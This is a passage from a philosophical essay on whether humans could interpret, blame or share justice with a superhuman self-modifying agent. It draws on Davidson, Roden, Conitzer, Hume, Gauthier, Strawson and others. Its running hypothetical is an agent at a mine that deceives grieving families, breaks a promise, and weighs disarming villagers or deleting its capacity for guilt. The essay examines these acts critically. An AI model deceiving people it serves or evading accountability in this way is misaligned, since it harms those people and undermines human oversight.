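Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, though Davidson thought anyone who wants to understand others has to make it. On Rawling's account, we must interpret a speaker as largely rational and as having largely true beliefs, at least about her immediate surroundings. The agent at the mine is easy to interpret in this way because it is right about the miners, the road and the families, and acts sensibly to get the work finished. We disagree with it about deceit, but we can identify this disagreement only because we agree with it about so much else. An agent can therefore revise its values from scratch and remain interpretable.

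Davidson also drew the stronger conclusion that nothing could ever entitle us to say that another speaker's concepts or beliefs were completely unlike ours. If we could translate nothing that a creature produced, we would have no reason to think it was speaking. Georgetown University's *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests the objection that he confuses whether a community speaks a language with whether we have reason to believe it does.

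Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, criticises the related view that someone has a belief if and only if an ideal human interpreter would attribute it to them. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit, think "a rabbit", show no sign of having seen it, and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit, but someone who knew only your actual behaviour could not have discovered this. Byrne adds that the view seems to rule out believers whose language humans could not interpret, which may be a reason to reject it. According to Edward, Thomas Nagel thought that anyone who denies that superior beings could conceive of things we never could is committed to a form of idealism, the view that nothing is independent of minds.

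If Davidson is right, an agent we could never interpret does not lie, because it has no intention to deceive anyone. His critics would allow that such an agent might be lying to us without our being able to tell.

### Roden's hyperplastic agent

The philosopher David Roden has described an agent that might be impossible to interpret. The agent is part of his defence of speculative posthumanism, the claim that human technology could give rise to powerful nonhuman agents (Roden 2018, *Disconnection at the Limit*). These might be machines, altered humans or uploaded minds. They would be posthuman because they no longer depended on the vast system of people and tools that includes even toothbrushes. Roden does not claim that they would be better than us.

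Some philosophers think that any agent that rewrites itself would still have to justify its actions by shared reasons and norms, as people do. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden calls these views bounded posthumanism. He rejects them and thinks we can learn what posthuman agents are like only from experience or by making them.

Roden's most extreme example is the hyperplastic agent, which *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* defines as an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its power to make such changes. A person with unpleasant memories of the taste of milk might need hours of therapy to get over them, whereas a hyperplastic agent would find and disconnect the pathways linking milk to those memories.

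Roden argues that nobody could understand such an agent in terms of beliefs and desires:

1. Every mental state depends on a physical state, so the agent can change any of its beliefs or desires by changing itself physically.
2. No laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones, so the agent cannot work out from a planned alteration what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Past experience does not help much, because regularities that held under its old design may fail under the new one.
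4. The agent cannot even assume, as we do, that it will keep a belief until it meets contrary evidence, because one of its own alterations might remove the belief first.
5. The concepts of belief and desire are therefore useless to it for planning alterations or for predicting itself and others of its kind.
6. Humans could not use these concepts to understand it either, and charity depends on them, so we could not interpret it.

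The second step relies on Davidson's theory that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. Physical laws may cover what happens in her brain, but no strict law links seeing blood in a kitchen to believing that a murder has happened. When we attribute a belief to Helen, we try to make sense of everything she says and does, so new evidence about the rest of her life can always lead us to revise the attribution. Physical descriptions do not depend on making sense of her this way.

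### Testing the argument

The argument doesn't justify its step from "no strict laws" to "no reliable predictions". Anaesthetists can predict that a patient will stop feeling pain even though they can't reduce pain to physics. Roden would reply that such predictions work because human bodies stay much the same, while a hyperplastic agent may change its whole design.

But the agent could test an alteration on a copy of itself. It would alter the copy, prevent it from changing itself further, and spend a day watching it and asking it questions. If mental states depend on physical ones, as Roden assumes, then making the same change to the agent in the same surroundings should have the same effect on its beliefs and desires. The agent needs no general law to predict that effect. If it could make no sense of the altered copy, it would have a good reason not to change itself in that way.

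The fourth step is also weaker because mental states depend on physical ones. If the agent does not change its physical structure, its own alterations cannot remove its beliefs. Similarly, I can predict that I will walk to work tomorrow even though I could break my leg this evening. What a belief is about can depend on the agent's other beliefs, so the agent may have to leave much of its structure unchanged to keep even one. Roden's definition allows it to do so.

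An agent that can rewrite itself would often have reason to keep some of its aims stable. During the week in which it deceives the families, the agent at the mine has to remember what it told them and keep wanting the access road clear. Suppose it alters itself 1,000 times that week, and each alteration has a 0.1 per cent chance of unexpectedly removing this aim. The chance that the aim survives all of them is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. To carry out long plans reliably, the agent would have to alter itself less often or learn to predict the effects better. If it wanted to cooperate with other agents, they would also need some assurance that it would still honour an agreement the following week. An agent stable enough to plan and cooperate would have some lasting aims that interpreters could try to describe.

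Roden accepts that a hyperplastic agent would not alter itself arbitrarily. Its "Agenda" would include staying alive and keeping its power to change itself, but it would have to state this Agenda in terms of its physical constitution. However, an enduring Agenda that guides what the agent does looks very much like a set of desires. Davidson imagined a minister who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of thoughts and feelings. The minister could not be sure that anything had changed, since people might use the new phrases just as they had used the old words. Likewise, if the agent does whatever will keep it in "state 40", and is in state 40 only when the road is clear, we can reasonably say that it wants the road clear.

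Even if the agent had no use for the concept of desire, it might still have desires. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett places having a belief somewhere between being infected with a virus, which is an objective fact about someone, and having style. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* includes his example of Martians who predict everything humans do from physics alone, without thinking of us as having beliefs. Dennett argues that these Martians would miss objective patterns in our behaviour that can be described only by attributing beliefs and desires to us.

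Roden could answer that humans have such patterns and his agent does not. This may be true over a year in which the agent redesigns itself every night. But to decide whether its reports to the families were malicious, we need to know what it wanted when it made them, and a pattern that lasts an afternoon may be enough for that. The argument shows at most that we could not use beliefs and desires to predict the agent from one redesign to the next.

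Roden has another reply, from Davidson. Davidson held that to have a belief is to hold something true, so a believer must understand that it might be mistaken. To understand that, it needs the concept of belief, which he thought requires language. A dog may know that its master is home, and its master may be the president of a bank. Davidson doubted that we can make sense of asking whether the dog also knows that the president of the bank is home. By this standard, an agent that had lost the concept of belief would have no beliefs.

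Many people will think this standard is too strict, since it also seems to deny beliefs to babies. But the agent at the mine meets it, because it chooses its words by predicting what the families will believe. It therefore has the concept of belief, even if it never applies that concept to itself.

Roden has been cautious about how far to take the argument. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he argued that we have no grounds for thinking posthumans would be uninterpretable in principle. Beings that could think in both human and posthuman ways might act as go-betweens. In 2018 he called hyperplasticity an ideal limit and acknowledged that perhaps nothing in a world like ours comes close to it.

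### An agent nobody could recognise

If Roden's argument did succeed, it would raise a puzzle, which he presents as a conversation between two sea monsters. Scylla holds that there could be agents we cannot recognise as agents, so the concept extends further than our ability to apply it. Charybdis finds this absurd, holds that an agent must be recognisable as one, and concludes that hyperplastic beings would not be agents. Roden thinks this leaves Charybdis with the empty claim that agents are whatever we call agents.

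Scylla's position is not absurd in itself. There could be a poison that no test will ever detect, but we know it would be a poison because it harms whoever swallows it. It is much harder to say what would make something an agent if we could not recognise it as one. Roden elsewhere treats an agent as a system that maintains itself, but he points out that a hyperplastic being might have no fixed form to maintain. His definition also requires that the being can change "without compromising its agency", so he needs to explain what it would mean for its agency to survive.

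An intermediary might help us interpret an agent that we cannot understand directly. Davidson imagined a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, who claims to be translating Plutonian, which we cannot. He objected that we would have to wonder whether we had understood that claim correctly. But we could test the Saturnian on human languages that we know but the Saturnian has never encountered. If it translated those well, we would have some reason to trust its translations of Plutonian. Similarly, a machine that had proved good at interpreting other minds could give us some evidence that the agent at the mine had acted from malice, even if we could not follow the machine's reasons.

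### Judges who are like ants

We might also fail to judge a superhuman agent because we cannot understand what it is doing, even if it has ordinary beliefs and desires. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this possibility through seven imaginary memoirs. The narrators are humans whom ants have aligned with the ants' interests, so the humans stand for superintelligent AI and the ants for us.

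In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release each animal right beside a colony, and spear it, sometimes after it has eaten many ants. Conitzer says the ants would think this worse than having no humans at all if they understood it, but they cannot grasp the concept of an anteater farm. If they could judge the humans by what they saw, they might even praise them as protectors. The farms would still harm the ants, so the ants' limitations affect what they can know about the humans, but not whether a judgement about the humans is true.

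In another memoir, the ants' most important concepts are sacred. The humans have filled other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting ants, but they may not change the structure of an ant hill or move the ants into space. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. He also doubts that anyone could neatly separate what may change from what may not. Forbidding changes to a concept also doesn't make it fit new situations. If we told a superhuman agent never to interfere with families, it would have to decide whether an exact copy of someone's mind was a member of their family, and our present use of the word doesn't settle this.

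The narrator of the last memoir builds spaceships that carry ants at nearly the speed of light, so that the ants can watch other colonies develop quickly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this if they understood what humans understand. Its members disagree about how to interpret the ants, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would be very different from real ants. The Council might simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be relying mainly on its own view of what is good for them.

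This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a superhuman agent by asking what we would think if we understood it. That question is clear enough when we lack only a piece of information, such as that a drink is poisoned, but much less clear when we would need a different kind of mind to understand the answer.

But the comparison with ants may exaggerate our difficulty. A human, unlike an ant, can understand what an anteater farm is from a one-sentence explanation. We also have very general concepts, such as harm and consent, that we can apply to things our ancestors never imagined. Conitzer considers whether humans could, with enough help, learn to understand everything important that a superintelligence understood. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But physicists can use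 quantum theory to predict what a device will do, and people can often judge whether the device has hurt anyone without understanding the theory.

### Values beyond our grasp

It is harder to judge what a posthuman life would be worth to the being living it. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden describes a paradox of "accounting and discounting". If our technology may create posthumans, we ought to take account of whether their lives would be good or bad, but we might be unable to understand their values. Discounting those values because we cannot understand them would be irresponsible.

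Roden's main example is a being that has experiences but no sense of itself as a subject that persists through time. Such a being might be unable to think of its life as going well or badly. Liberals value people's ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, and it is unclear how they could apply this standard to such a being. Roden also discusses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up and pulverise inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. As a novelist, Stross can stipulate that this future is dreadful, but Roden thinks that if we met real posthumans, we could not assume that a world containing only them would be worse than one containing only us.

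Roden's solution is to wait until posthumans exist, or to become posthuman ourselves. He thinks nobody can predict the morally important features of posthumans, so we can evaluate posthumans only once they have begun to emerge. Since we have an interest in evaluating them, he concludes that we have an interest in helping to create them. He recognises that this could end very badly, but argues that a ban on every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including the decision to give a technology up. A more selective ban, he argues, would require evidence we will not have until posthumans are close to emerging.

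This argument gives too much weight to our interest in evaluating posthumans. Wanting to know whether a mushroom is poisonous is a poor reason to eat it, especially if we lose little by leaving it alone. Becoming posthuman may not be a fair test either. If the change altered our values, we might approve of it only because of our new ones. Roden himself accepted in 2018 that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting our deliberation.

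The paradox also does not rule out every moral judgment. In Stross's story, we may be unable to say whether the future as a whole is better or worse than the present, because we do not know what the software agents' existence is worth. But we do know what happens to the people on the planets, and we can count their deaths as a terrible loss without settling that comparison.

### What we can judge without knowing the agent's mind

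In the mine case, too, we need to know about the families, but nothing about the agent's mind, to see that the false reports harmed them. The reports gave them a week of hope before they had to face their loss. A broken loudspeaker playing a recording of knocking for a week could have harmed them just as much.

We would not call the loudspeaker cruel. For the reports to be cruel, the agent must at least have known that the families would suffer and given this too little weight. For the reports to be malicious, it must have wanted the families to suffer. The reports were dishonest only if the agent was trying to make the families believe something it did not believe itself. An agent that predicted how human bodies move using only physics, as Dennett's Martians do, might produce the same sounds only because those sounds keep bodies off the road. The families would still believe something false,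 but it would be doubtful whether the agent had lied to them.

To call the thing at the mine cruel, we would need to show more than that it was an agent in some thinner sense. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Roden's *Posthuman Life* points out that he tries to define agency without any human psychology, and that posthumans who are agents may not be moral agents. If the thing merely kept itself going by exploiting its surroundings, we could say that it had harmed the families and take steps to stop it, but we could not yet say that it had been cruel to them.

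A true description of what an agent did remains true after the agent rewrites itself. Suppose that on Monday we can still interpret the agent, and it decides to deceive the families with a false report, knowing what this will do to them. On Tuesday night it rewrites itself so thoroughly that nobody can find a belief or a desire in it, but the reports continue. Monday's report is still a cruel lie, but we may be able to say only that Thursday's report was false and hurt the people who heard it.

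## Could such an agent share justice and blame with humans?

The families at the mine can correctly call Monday's report a cruel lie, but it does not follow that the agent owes them an answer for it. "Owed", "unjust" and "to blame" describe relations between two parties, and several philosophers have thought that some of these words stop applying when the parties are too unequal.

### The circumstances of justice

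In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks which virtues the gods could have. He finds it "ridiculous to conceive the gods engaged in trade and restoring deposits". They cannot be brave, because it makes no sense to imagine them in danger, and they have nobody to be generous to. Praising them for having no evil desires would be an insult. He concludes that contemplation is the only activity left for them.

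Some of this applies to a superhuman agent. If it keeps a backup of itself, it isn't brave when it sends a robot into a burning tunnel, because it risks only the robot. Aristotle's gods have no occasion to be just or unjust because they don't trade with anyone. But the agent told the widow that it would bring her husband's watch, which is rather like accepting a deposit. The gods' lack of such dealings doesn't show that an agent that has accepted a deposit may keep it.

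Hume, who had told Hutcheson that morality might concern only human life, gave a different reason in his second *Enquiry* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever make us feel "the effects of their resentment". He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but no duty of justice, and no obligation to respect anything as their property. In his view, justice exists because it is useful to everyone involved, and we would gain nothing by restraining ourselves toward these creatures. He also thought that a being able to survive and reproduce entirely alone would be incapable of justice.

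In the *Treatise*, Hume listed only two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) points out that Hume later added rough equality, and argues that he was thinking of women, who had to obey rules of chastity that men might have made without them. Hume also wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted" the Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice. These examples suggest that powerful people are quick to believe that nobody can resist them. A superhuman agent might be less prone to this mistake, but if it correctly judged that humans could not hurt it, Hume's condition of rough equality would not be met.

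Humans would then depend on the agent's compassion, which it may have deleted when it revised its values. The agent would have no claim of justice on humans either. A miner who took one of its drill bits might be very unwise, but he would not be treating the agent unjustly.

Baier objects that rules can protect people who did not make them. Adults, for example, can agree on laws that give children rights. She therefore reads Hume as saying only that the weak cannot count on such protection. On this reading, superhuman agents could include humans in the rules they made for one another, but humans would have no way to insist on it.

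### Morality as mutual advantage

David Gauthier developed the idea that justice must benefit everyone into a detailed theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. They can produce more together than separately, but each would do best by cheating while the others kept their word. They can solve this problem by becoming disposed to keep agreements with others who are disposed to do the same. Moral rules are the ones they would accept in a fair bargain.

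In 2013 Gauthier proposed a way to choose between possible agreements. For each party, we divide what it gains from cooperating by what it would gain if it received all the benefits. The best agreement makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two villages mine ore separately, then consider working together. Elsewhere, the agent and a village consider doing the same. The figures are tonnes a month:

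| | First party alone | Second party alone | Together | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two villages | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| The agent and a village | 1,000 | 10 | 1,012 | 2 |

Under Gauthier's rule, each side gets half the gain. The two villages end up with 15 tonnes each, 50 per cent more than before. The agent ends up with 1,001 tonnes, a gain of 0.1 per cent, and its partner village with 11. Losing even a little mining time would therefore make cooperation pointless for the agent. If it could have mined 3 tonnes in the time it takes to consult the villagers, it would lose even if it kept the whole gain of 2. No agreement could then benefit both sides, so under the theory they would have no duties of justice to each other.

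The agent might do better still by seizing the village's ore. Gauthier excludes this with a rule, adapted from John Locke, that before bargaining starts, nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's. But the rule exists because people will not reliably keep an agreement forced on them. The agent doesn't need the villagers to keep an agreement, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

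The villagers would be in a stronger position if they could do damage. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 1 per cent chance that they will wreck equipment worth 500 tonnes to the agent, which is an expected loss of 5 tonnes. An agreement in which the agent gives up 3 tonnes and gains 1 leaves it only 2 tonnes worse off, so it should agree. But if it could disarm the villagers for less than 2 tonnes, it would have reason to do that instead.

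Critics object that the theory leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, who may have little to offer the powerful and no way to threaten them. If a theory implies that we owe a severely disabled person no justice, we seem to have more reason to doubt the theory than the duty. The same argument can be made for the villagers.

In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) defends contractarianism as more inclusive than its critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, have suggested. He argues that it can give human persons equal moral standing in some respects, and many animals enough standing to require "decent treatment". This could happen if some of the bargainers care about beings who cannot bargain. Dog owners, for example, would reject rules that permitted cruelty to dogs. If some superhuman agents were fond of humans, and the others needed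 those agents' cooperation, humans might get similar protection. But Cohen also thinks the theory may give some beings more moral standing than others, so humans might get little more than decent treatment.

### Justification without equal power

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also uses agreement, but it does not start from self-interest. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose the agent proposes a principle that allows the strong to break promises to the weak whenever keeping them is inconvenient. The widow could reasonably reject it, because it would take away her assurance to save the agent ten minutes. Her objection would hold even if she could not punish the agent or offer it anything.

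Other inequalities do matter on Scanlon's view, because what someone can reasonably reject depends partly on how much a principle would burden them. If an agent thought a million times faster than a human and could do nothing else while it fetched the watch, the ten minutes would seem to it like 19 years. It could reasonably reject a principle that required it to go. The agent at the mine could not object on these grounds, because it can send a robot and continue with its other work. But we may not know what burdens a mind very unlike ours, or how to compare that burden with a widow's grief.

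Some contractualists have tried to include more people by basing duties on shared goals, since children and many people with disabilities can share goals with us even if they cannot negotiate agreements. The agent and the families once shared the goal of getting the miners out alive, which might explain why its lie seems a betrayal as well as a harm. Shared goals would not explain what the agent owed humans once it no longer had any in common with them.

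### What blame requires

Blame seems to require less equality than justice does on Hume's view. The weak creatures Hume imagines cannot make their masters feel their resentment, but Baier notes that they can still resent their position.

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and similar feelings "reactive attitudes". They are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. If someone steps on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt.

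Strawson distinguished two reasons we might stop resenting a man who has hurt us. We may learn that he slipped and so showed no ill will, though we still see him as someone we could resent on another occasion. Or we may learn that he is severely deranged. We then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or avoid.

Unlike the man who slipped, the agent has no excuse. If it had intentions, it knew what it was telling the families and did not care what they would suffer. It isn't deranged either, but it takes the objective attitude to everyone, since it predicts and steers people. This alone should not exempt it from blame, because a swindler manages his victims in much the same way and they are right to resent him. Yet the swindler usually resents people who cheat him, so he knows from experience what his victims are complaining about.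 If the agent has no reactive attitudes of its own, resenting it may be more like resenting a tiger, even though the agent is good at planning.

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) offers a test of whether humans could hold such an agent accountable. If someone is standing on your foot, you could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone able to relieve it a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. Darwall thinks that blame involves a demand of this second kind, which makes sense only if the other person can recognise your authority to make it and can act for that reason. Anyone we hold accountable must therefore be able to hold themselves accountable, as people do when they feel guilty. They need not do so, however, so a defiant thief is still to blame if he could recognise that he has wronged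 someone.

To pass Darwall's test, the agent would have to be able to accept that the families were entitled to the truth, and to tell them the truth for that reason. It would not pass if it only predicted everything they would say to it and apologised to keep the access road clear.

### Deleting guilt, memory and the self

Suppose the agent deleted its capacity for guilt before it lied to the families. It still seems reasonable to treat the agent as accountable for as long as it can restore that capacity. Similarly, a man who ignores a letter because he can't read it without his glasses has no excuse if they are in his pocket. The agent may not want to restore the capacity, but that doesn't excuse it, just as a defiant thief isn't excused because he doesn't want to feel guilty. A human psychopath's case is different if he really cannot recognise other people's claims, because he cannot acquire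 the ability by deciding to.

If the deletion is permanent, the agent can still be to blame for the deletion and for what it did before. But the families can no longer demand an answer from it, just as we can blame the dead but cannot demand an answer from them.

Deleting memories makes less difference. A man who has forgotten a debt can still acknowledge it if his creditor shows him a signed note. Likewise, the agent could listen to the widow's recording of its promise and accept that it had made one. How much she should resent the agent would depend on why it lost the memory. If it erased the memory to avoid keeping the promise, that would be a further wrong, like shredding evidence. If it routinely erases old records to save storage, it may only have been careless.

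The hardest case is an agent that replaces itself with a successor that runs on the same machines but has none of its aims or memories. The successor could inherit the agent's debts without inheriting the blame. Similarly, a company that takes over another may inherit its debts, but we do not blame the new managers for frauds the old ones committed. Because the successor controls the tunnel and the robots, the widow may have a claim on it for the watch even though it has shown her no ill will. If the agent instead copies itself exactly after breaking the promise, she may resent both copies, but together they owe her only one watch.

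An agent with these powers may also find it difficult to make new promises, because people who knew about its powers would not rely on its word as the widow did. They might want a robot whose instructions the agent could not change, which they could rely on without having to trust the agent.

### Could a superior being have a higher moral status?

A superhuman agent that kept its moral concepts, or developed better ones, might claim that humans owe it more than they owe one another. This would be a claim about moral status. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020), drawing on Nicholas Agar, treats moral status as an entitlement to certain good treatment and to protection from certain harms. Many people believe that persons have a higher moral status than rats, and that scientists may therefore kill rats, but not people, in important experiments. A post-person would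 be a being with a higher moral status than a person.

Superior abilities do not by themselves give an agent a higher moral status. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone who can run at 100 miles per hour, which seems to have no bearing on their moral status. It also reports Allen Buchanan's 2009 argument that no enhancement could raise anyone above the status of a person. Buchanan thinks personhood is a threshold, so every being that meets it has the same status. Following Kant, he bases that status on the capacity to be accountable for reasons. Beings who reasoned much better than we do might be more admirable, but they would not count for more, just as a voter who knows more about politics doesn't get an extra vote.

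Defenders of post-persons ask us to imagine descendants of humans who learn a dozen languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it, reach correct moral judgements under stress and almost never act against those judgements. These post-persons might regard us as unreliable moral agents. We can expect a trained dog not to bite visitors, but we don't think dogs are accountable enough to count as persons. Post-persons could say the same about us. If a large enough difference in accountability gives us a higher moral status than dogs, post-persons would have about as good a reason to claim a higher status than ours.

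Buchanan replies that even the cleverest dogs are not accountable for reasons. This seems right if accountability means being able to ask whether a demand is justified. A dog can learn not to bite without considering whether it owes this to anyone, whereas a human could probably follow much of a post-person's moral argument, given time and help. The analogy would be stronger if post-persons could grasp moral reasons that no human could ever understand. But we would then have to decide whether understanding those reasons affects moral status, or is more like being able to run at 100 miles per hour, which does not.

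Another solution is to give up levels of moral status and say that all beings who can feel matter morally, though their interests may differ. Imagine four people and a dog in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Most of us think it should be the dog, and we can explain this without ranking the dog below the people, because it has less to lose by dying. But a superhuman agent on board with a thousand years of rich experience ahead of it and no backup might have much more to lose than any of the humans. If so, the same reasoning would favor sacrificing a human over the agent, even without levels of status.

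Even if a superior being did count for more, it would not owe us less. Its higher status might entitle it to a place in the lifeboat, but not to save ten minutes by breaking a promise to the widow. The post-persons in the example would also be unusually reliable at keeping their word, whereas the agent at the mine has stopped asking moral questions.

By revising its values, the agent may even have reduced its moral status. Gray argues that radical enhancement could have this effect. Buchanan bases the status of persons on the capacity to recognise the demands of others. If the agent permanently deleted this capacity, it would lose the basis for that status, however intelligent it remained. If it could still suffer, its suffering would still matter, but it might not have the special protection that persons have.

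### Extraterrestrial and artificial persons

Some writers have argued that beings with a superior morality probably exist on other planets and that we should look for them. They argue that we should seek moral education, and that beings who reason better about morality and always act on their conclusions could provide it. Our galaxy has billions of Earth-like planets, most of them much older than Earth. Any technological civilisation risks destroying itself, so those that have lasted longest are likely to be the ones that improved their morality. They are also the ones we are most likely to find.

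This reasoning shows at most that the survivors had become good at not destroying themselves. A ruthless dictatorship or a single agent with no rivals might manage that. Even if the survivors had learned to treat one another justly, Hume's condition suggests they might not extend justice to a much weaker species. We would also have to recognise that their morality was better than ours, not merely different, before we could learn from it.

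Artificial persons raise similar worries. Philosophers have warned that they might differ from us so radically that the two groups could not live peacefully in the same territory, so we can't assume that humans and artificial persons would have the same reasons to respect each other as humans have among themselves. Others argue that artificial moral agents with minds like ours would plausibly be conscious, have wills of their own and deserve rights similar to ours. Neither side could then simply control the other. Each would need some power to check the other, which would require something like Hume's circumstances of justice, and these would be very hard to bring about. If Hume was right that justice needs a rough balance of power, people would have to establish that balance before such agents became strong enough to refuse it.

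## Moral change and moral disorientation

Europeans once thought that a gentleman's honour could require him to fight a duel. Their descendants gave up this idea and many others but still had a morality. An agent that revises its values might do the same on a larger scale, or it might end up with no morality at all. We need some way to tell which has happened.

If a mine rescuer used to think it kind to hide bad news from families and now thinks it wrong, he has changed a moral belief. Suppose he also used to count only false statements as lies, but after hearing about a crew that played a recording of knocking, he counts that as a lie too. He has then changed his concept of a lie, or at least where he draws its boundary.

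Now suppose a company offers the widows a program that speaks in their husbands' voices and says what the husbands would probably have said. The widows know what it is, but some soon talk to it as if they did not. The rescuer can't tell whether giving it to them is a form of deceit. This is a case of moral disorientation, because he still condemns deceit and has not redefined it, but no longer knows how the concept applies. Learning more about the program might not help, because he doesn't know which facts would settle the question.

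### Is disorientation a defect?

In *What we talk about when we talk about being disoriented* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Ami Harbin uses "disorientation" more broadly, for major experiences such as grief or illness that leave people unsure how to go on with their lives. She thinks these experiences can be morally valuable, though she notes that many philosophers have seen them mainly as a threat to a person's agency. In *Disorientation and Moral Life*, a review of Harbin's 2016 book of the same name, Springer finds two arguments for their moral value.

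One argument is that disorientation can improve people's characters. Someone who is seriously ill or bereaved may discover that they can't always find clarity by looking inside themselves, and may then become more sensitive to other people's struggles. The other argument concerns people who live with unjust institutions. A woman who wants to abolish prisons may also work to make them more bearable, and each project can seem to betray the other. Harbin thinks we should not admire only people who feel sure of what they must do, because the campaigner's doubts come from seeing her situation accurately.

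Springer replies that difficult experiences of any kind might make people more sensitive, and that the campaigner is not really lost but more like someone using two maps of the same town. Springer also points out that calling a person disoriented means judging that her perceptions and actions don't fit together. Observers may make this judgement simply because they don't want her to change in the way she is changing.

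Harbin's view gives us a reason not to be reassured by an agent that is never unsure what to do, though she does not recommend disorienting anyone on purpose. The agent at the mine did not hesitate before it deceived the families. An agent that compares all its options by how soon they finish the work will nearly always know how to go on, because it has stopped asking the questions that might have perplexed it.

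### How the Crow lost and rebuilt a concept

A whole people can become disoriented at once. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear discusses the Crow, a nation of buffalo hunters in the western United States who moved onto a reservation, more or less under pressure, near the end of the nineteenth century. Many years later their chief, Plenty Coups, said his people lost heart when the buffalo went away, and added, "After this nothing happened." Lear asks what Plenty Coups might have meant if this was true and not only an expression of sadness.

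Charles Taylor explains Lear's answer in The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior could win honour by "counting coups", which involved planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and holding that line or dying. This forced the enemy to recognise a boundary, which was important to a people who had to defend their hunting grounds as they moved. On the reservation, tribes no longer went to war with each other, so nothing anyone did with a stick could count as counting coups. Lear compares two ways of failing to get a buffalo burger. You can still order one and be disappointed if the last buffalo has died, but you can't even try if there are no restaurants and nobody remembers what ordering is.

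The Crow had lost the way of life by which they judged which acts were brave, though they had not decided that courage was unimportant. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." According to Metapsychology's *Radical Hope*, Lear thinks that every culture has a "blind spot" about its own destruction, so the Crow could hardly have prepared for the loss of their way of life.

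Plenty Coups found a way forward through an existing Crow practice, going into the wilderness to seek a dream. His dream foretold the end of the old life, but it also promised that the Crow would survive if they learned from others as the chickadee does. Crow tradition associated the bird with foresight. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, or hope for something good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups led his people into farming, encouraged the young to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories.

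Lear argues that Plenty Coups showed courage in a thinner sense, not tied to the battlefield. It meant facing a frightening situation clearly and without lashing out. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear does not say who was right, though Taylor thinks Lear's account favours Plenty Coups. But the two chiefs could understand what they were arguing about, which is some evidence that Plenty Coups had changed the concept of courage rather than abandoned it.

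In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says that he does not know what Plenty Coups meant, so his book shows how a concept could survive such a loss, not that this one did. A later event he describes is better evidence. After a year of struggle, a Crow curator named Nina Sanders put on an exhibition in Chicago, and a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups. Lear thinks that nobody in the old warrior culture could have made sense of this, but that Plenty Coups would have understood it if he had lived to see it.

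The Crow lost their concept because the world changed around them, whereas the agent at the mine gave up the concept of honesty by changing itself. The families still speak, listen and rely on what they hear, so honesty is as possible as it ever was. But a superhuman agent might do to humans something like what the reservation did to the Crow. If it managed everyone's affairs so well that nobody needed to rely on anyone else's word, people could still say "I promise", but they might no longer know what promising was for.

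### The mechanical ventilator

A single machine can disorient people. In the early 1950s, doctors began to use mechanical ventilators, which pump air into a patient's lungs. Some patients' hearts kept beating although recordings showed no brain activity. Doctors had a duty to care for the living and could take organs for transplant only from the dead, but they could not say whether these patients were alive or dead.

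*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the confusion over patients who would now be called brain-dead. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher said that "we had no language to describe them". Two years later, anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He left the definition of death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions about whether doctors could withdraw treatment. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for what came to be called brain death, which soon became authoritative. Surgeons still took organs only from the dead, but the concept of death had changed.

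Nickel and colleagues argue that a new technology is disruptive when it makes people morally uncertain, not simply when it changes their morality. They imagine people responding to the contraceptive pill by going from praising chastity to praising reproductive freedom as easily as someone gets used to a new city. Morality changes a great deal, but nobody is perplexed. With the ventilator, by contrast, people did not know which concepts and values to apply, and their distress led them to inquire. Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, compares two views of whether such uncertainty does harm. On one, it always does, because it stops people from knowing their obligations, while on the other, it does no harm if the innovation turns out to be for the best or if the uncertainty comes from a virtue of careful deliberation.

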